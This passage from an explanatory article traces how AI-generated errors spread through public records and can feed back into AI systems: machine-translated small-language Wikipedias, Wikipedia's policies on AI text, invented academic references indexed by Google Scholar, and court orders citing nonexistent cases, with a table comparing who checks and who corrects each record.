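The feared loop runs through training data. Developers of translation systems for a small language may find little text online except its Wikipedia. If earlier systems wrote that text, a new system can learn their errors as correct usage and repeat them in further articles. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, finds it hard to imagine that poor Wikipedia editions will not affect AI models for these languages.

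The evidence for Greenlandic shows that machine translation systems produced text and that people put it into the public record. That a later translation system learned from those pages is an inference, because developers seldom publish what they train on. A careful developer would have better material, since Greenland's government and newspapers publish in both Greenlandic and Danish. The loop also depended on people pasting the text, and it would have stopped if they had lost interest.

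Other Wikipedia editions may have more machine text. Volunteers working in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, which is spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. These estimates are informal, but such large shares matter for model collapse because keeping old human text protects a model only if enough of it exists.

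Closing the edition is a drastic correction that stops new errors from accumulating there, but it does not change the copies of Wikipedia that developers have already downloaded.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

English Wikipedia has far more editors, and over eight months they adopted increasingly strict rules. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs of being unreviewed chatbot output. The signs include phrases addressed to the chatbot's user and references that do not exist. In November they adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch with a language model. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for light copy-editing and for translation by people who know both languages well enough to check the result.

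That condition on translation addresses the problem that overwhelmed the Greenlandic edition. But each language edition sets its own rules, and a small one may have nobody to enforce them.

Wikipedia's ban on AI submissions works only when a volunteer recognises AI text and removes it, because the software lets almost anyone save an edit. A careful user can remove the obvious signs before posting. DiResta and Robertson write that Wikipedia blocks AI submissions, which is therefore slightly too strong.

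There is little evidence of how well the rules work. Researchers at Princeton University estimated in 2024 that more than 5% of new English articles from that August contained significant AI text. They used detectors set to flag 1% of older articles. Repeating that count on articles from after March 2026 would show whether the share has fallen, but not whether the rules caused the fall. Deletion counts are a poor substitute because they could rise with either better enforcement or more AI text.

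### References to papers that do not exist

A language model can produce a reference the way it produces any other text, by combining likely words. It may put a real researcher's name next to a plausible title and a real journal. An author who copies the reference without looking it up cites a paper that does not exist.

Citation indexes can make a nonexistent paper look real. Google Scholar, a search engine for research, creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. When several papers contain the same false reference, the index shows an entry with a title, authors and a citation count. An AI research tool checking whether the paper exists could find that entry, or the articles that cite the paper, and treat either as confirmation.

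In late 2025 Ben Williamson, who studies education policy at the University of Edinburgh, found such a reference under his own name while reviewing a manuscript. It credited a paper called "Education governance and datafication" to him and Nelli Piattoeva. They had published together on related subjects but had never written this paper. Google Scholar listed about 40 citations of it.

Forty citations of a false reference have at least three possible explanations. Authors may have copied it from one another, AI tools may have found it in published papers, or chatbots may have invented it repeatedly because the names and title fit together naturally. Only the second would complete the retrieval loop. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by comparing details such as page numbers and misspellings, and by asking the citing authors how they found the reference. The same unusual error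 in several citations would suggest a common source, while variations would suggest separate inventions.

False references also spread before language models existed. The publisher Elsevier once used an imaginary article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format references. In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing reported that nearly 400 publications had cited it. Most had apparently left the example in their reference lists by mistake, so a source can be cited hundreds of times without anyone reading or believing it.

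Recent counts show that false references now get past expert reviewers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported 100 invented references in 51 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A month earlier, it had reported that 50 of 300 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, each contained at least one. Comparing the two figures does not reveal how many false references reviewers removed, because the conferences are different and GPTZero did not present the 300 papers as a random sample. NeurIPS responded that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings.

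In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that at least seven sources cited in the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report did not exist. The White House called the problem a formatting issue and replaced the references on its website. Officials could do that within a day because they controlled the document.

To retract a paper, a journal has to investigate, publish a notice and persuade indexes to link to it. Cureus did not withdraw its 2024 paper citing the invented disease bixonimania until March 2026. The notice appears with the withdrawn paper, but anyone who had already copied a reference from that paper would not receive a warning. A retraction also might not remove the false work from an index, which may have collected the same reference from other papers.

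### Invented cases in court orders

Lawyers have submitted invented cases to courts since at least 2023. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about such filings. In most of them, a judge or an opposing lawyer caught the error before the court relied on it. A court order that cites an invented case is more serious, because courts and lawyers use earlier orders as authority.

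*Shahid v. Esaam* began as a Georgia divorce case. The wife asked a trial court to reopen it, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, as lawyers commonly do in American state courts.

The wife appealed and pointed out the invented cases. Lynch's reply did not explain them, and the Georgia Court of Appeals counted 11 bogus citations among the 15 in her brief. On 30 June 2025 the court vacated the order, sent the case back and fined Lynch $2,500. The judges wrote that the irregularities suggested she had used generative AI, but did not establish which tool she had used or how she had used it.

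If a language model invented the cases, its output entered the public record through a lawyer and a judge. Nothing here shows that a second AI system found the order, and the bogus citations in the later brief may have been newly invented.

Two federal judges withdrew orders the following month. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion on 30 June allowing a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to continue. The opinion attributed invented quotations to real cases and misstated the outcomes of three. CorMedix's lawyers listed the errors in a letter, and Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate replaced an order of 20 July that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

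Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Before Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion, shareholders suing Outlook Therapeutics had submitted it to their own court as supporting authority. The defendants' lawyers then checked it and found the errors. Within about three weeks, a chatbot's false quotation had entered an opinion, and the opinion had entered another lawsuit. People passed it on at each step, so this was not a full turn of the feedback loop either.

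There appears to be no public report of a legal research tool retrieving one of these orders and relying on its false authorities. Commercial legal databases offer some protection because they hold no text for an invented case and they mark decisions that a court has reversed or withdrawn. The published opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* also includes the appeal judges' explanation that the cases were bogus.

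A false quotation from a real case is harder to catch, because checking that the case exists won't expose the error. A general chatbot could also find the withdrawn opinion in a free archive, where it may carry no warning. Wingate's original order disappeared from the court's public docket, which made the order harder to cite but also made it harder for outsiders to check what had gone wrong.

### Who checks and who can correct

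The cases differ most in who had a reason to look for the error.

| Record | Who checks before entry | Who can correct it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | Grok | Grok, sometimes after a reader's suggestion | Typical decisions took about three minutes at first, then none came for months |
| English Wikipedia | Usually nobody | Almost any reader | Administrators can delete unreviewed AI articles at once |
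| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Usually nobody | In practice, one or two speakers | Errors built up until the edition closed |
| Journals and conferences | Editors and expert reviewers | Editors and publishers | Cureus withdrew its paper in 2026, after publishing it in 2024 |
| Courts | The judge and staff | The same judge or a higher court | Neals withdrew his opinion after 23 days |

Courts corrected their errors quickly because the losing side had a reason to check every citation and usually had a lawyer to do it. Few readers of a journal article have a comparable reason to look up all its references. Wikipedia does little checking before an edit appears, but compensates by letting many people correct it and keeping a public history of every change. This failed on the Greenlandic Wikipedia because almost no readers were able to correct the text.

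Grokipedia made the fastest decisions of all while its software was running. But the same model wrote the articles, proposed most of the changes and judged them, so a factual error in the model could affect all three steps. When the software stopped, the subject of a false biography had no one else on the site to appeal to.

A search service that fetches the current page retrieves a correction at once, but stored copies and already trained models can keep the error. If a correction includes an explanation, as in the Georgia appeal, a search system can find that explanation alongside the error. When the White House replaced its references, and when the Mississippi order was removed from the docket, the error disappeared from the official page, but nothing there would identify it as an error to a system that had found an older copy.
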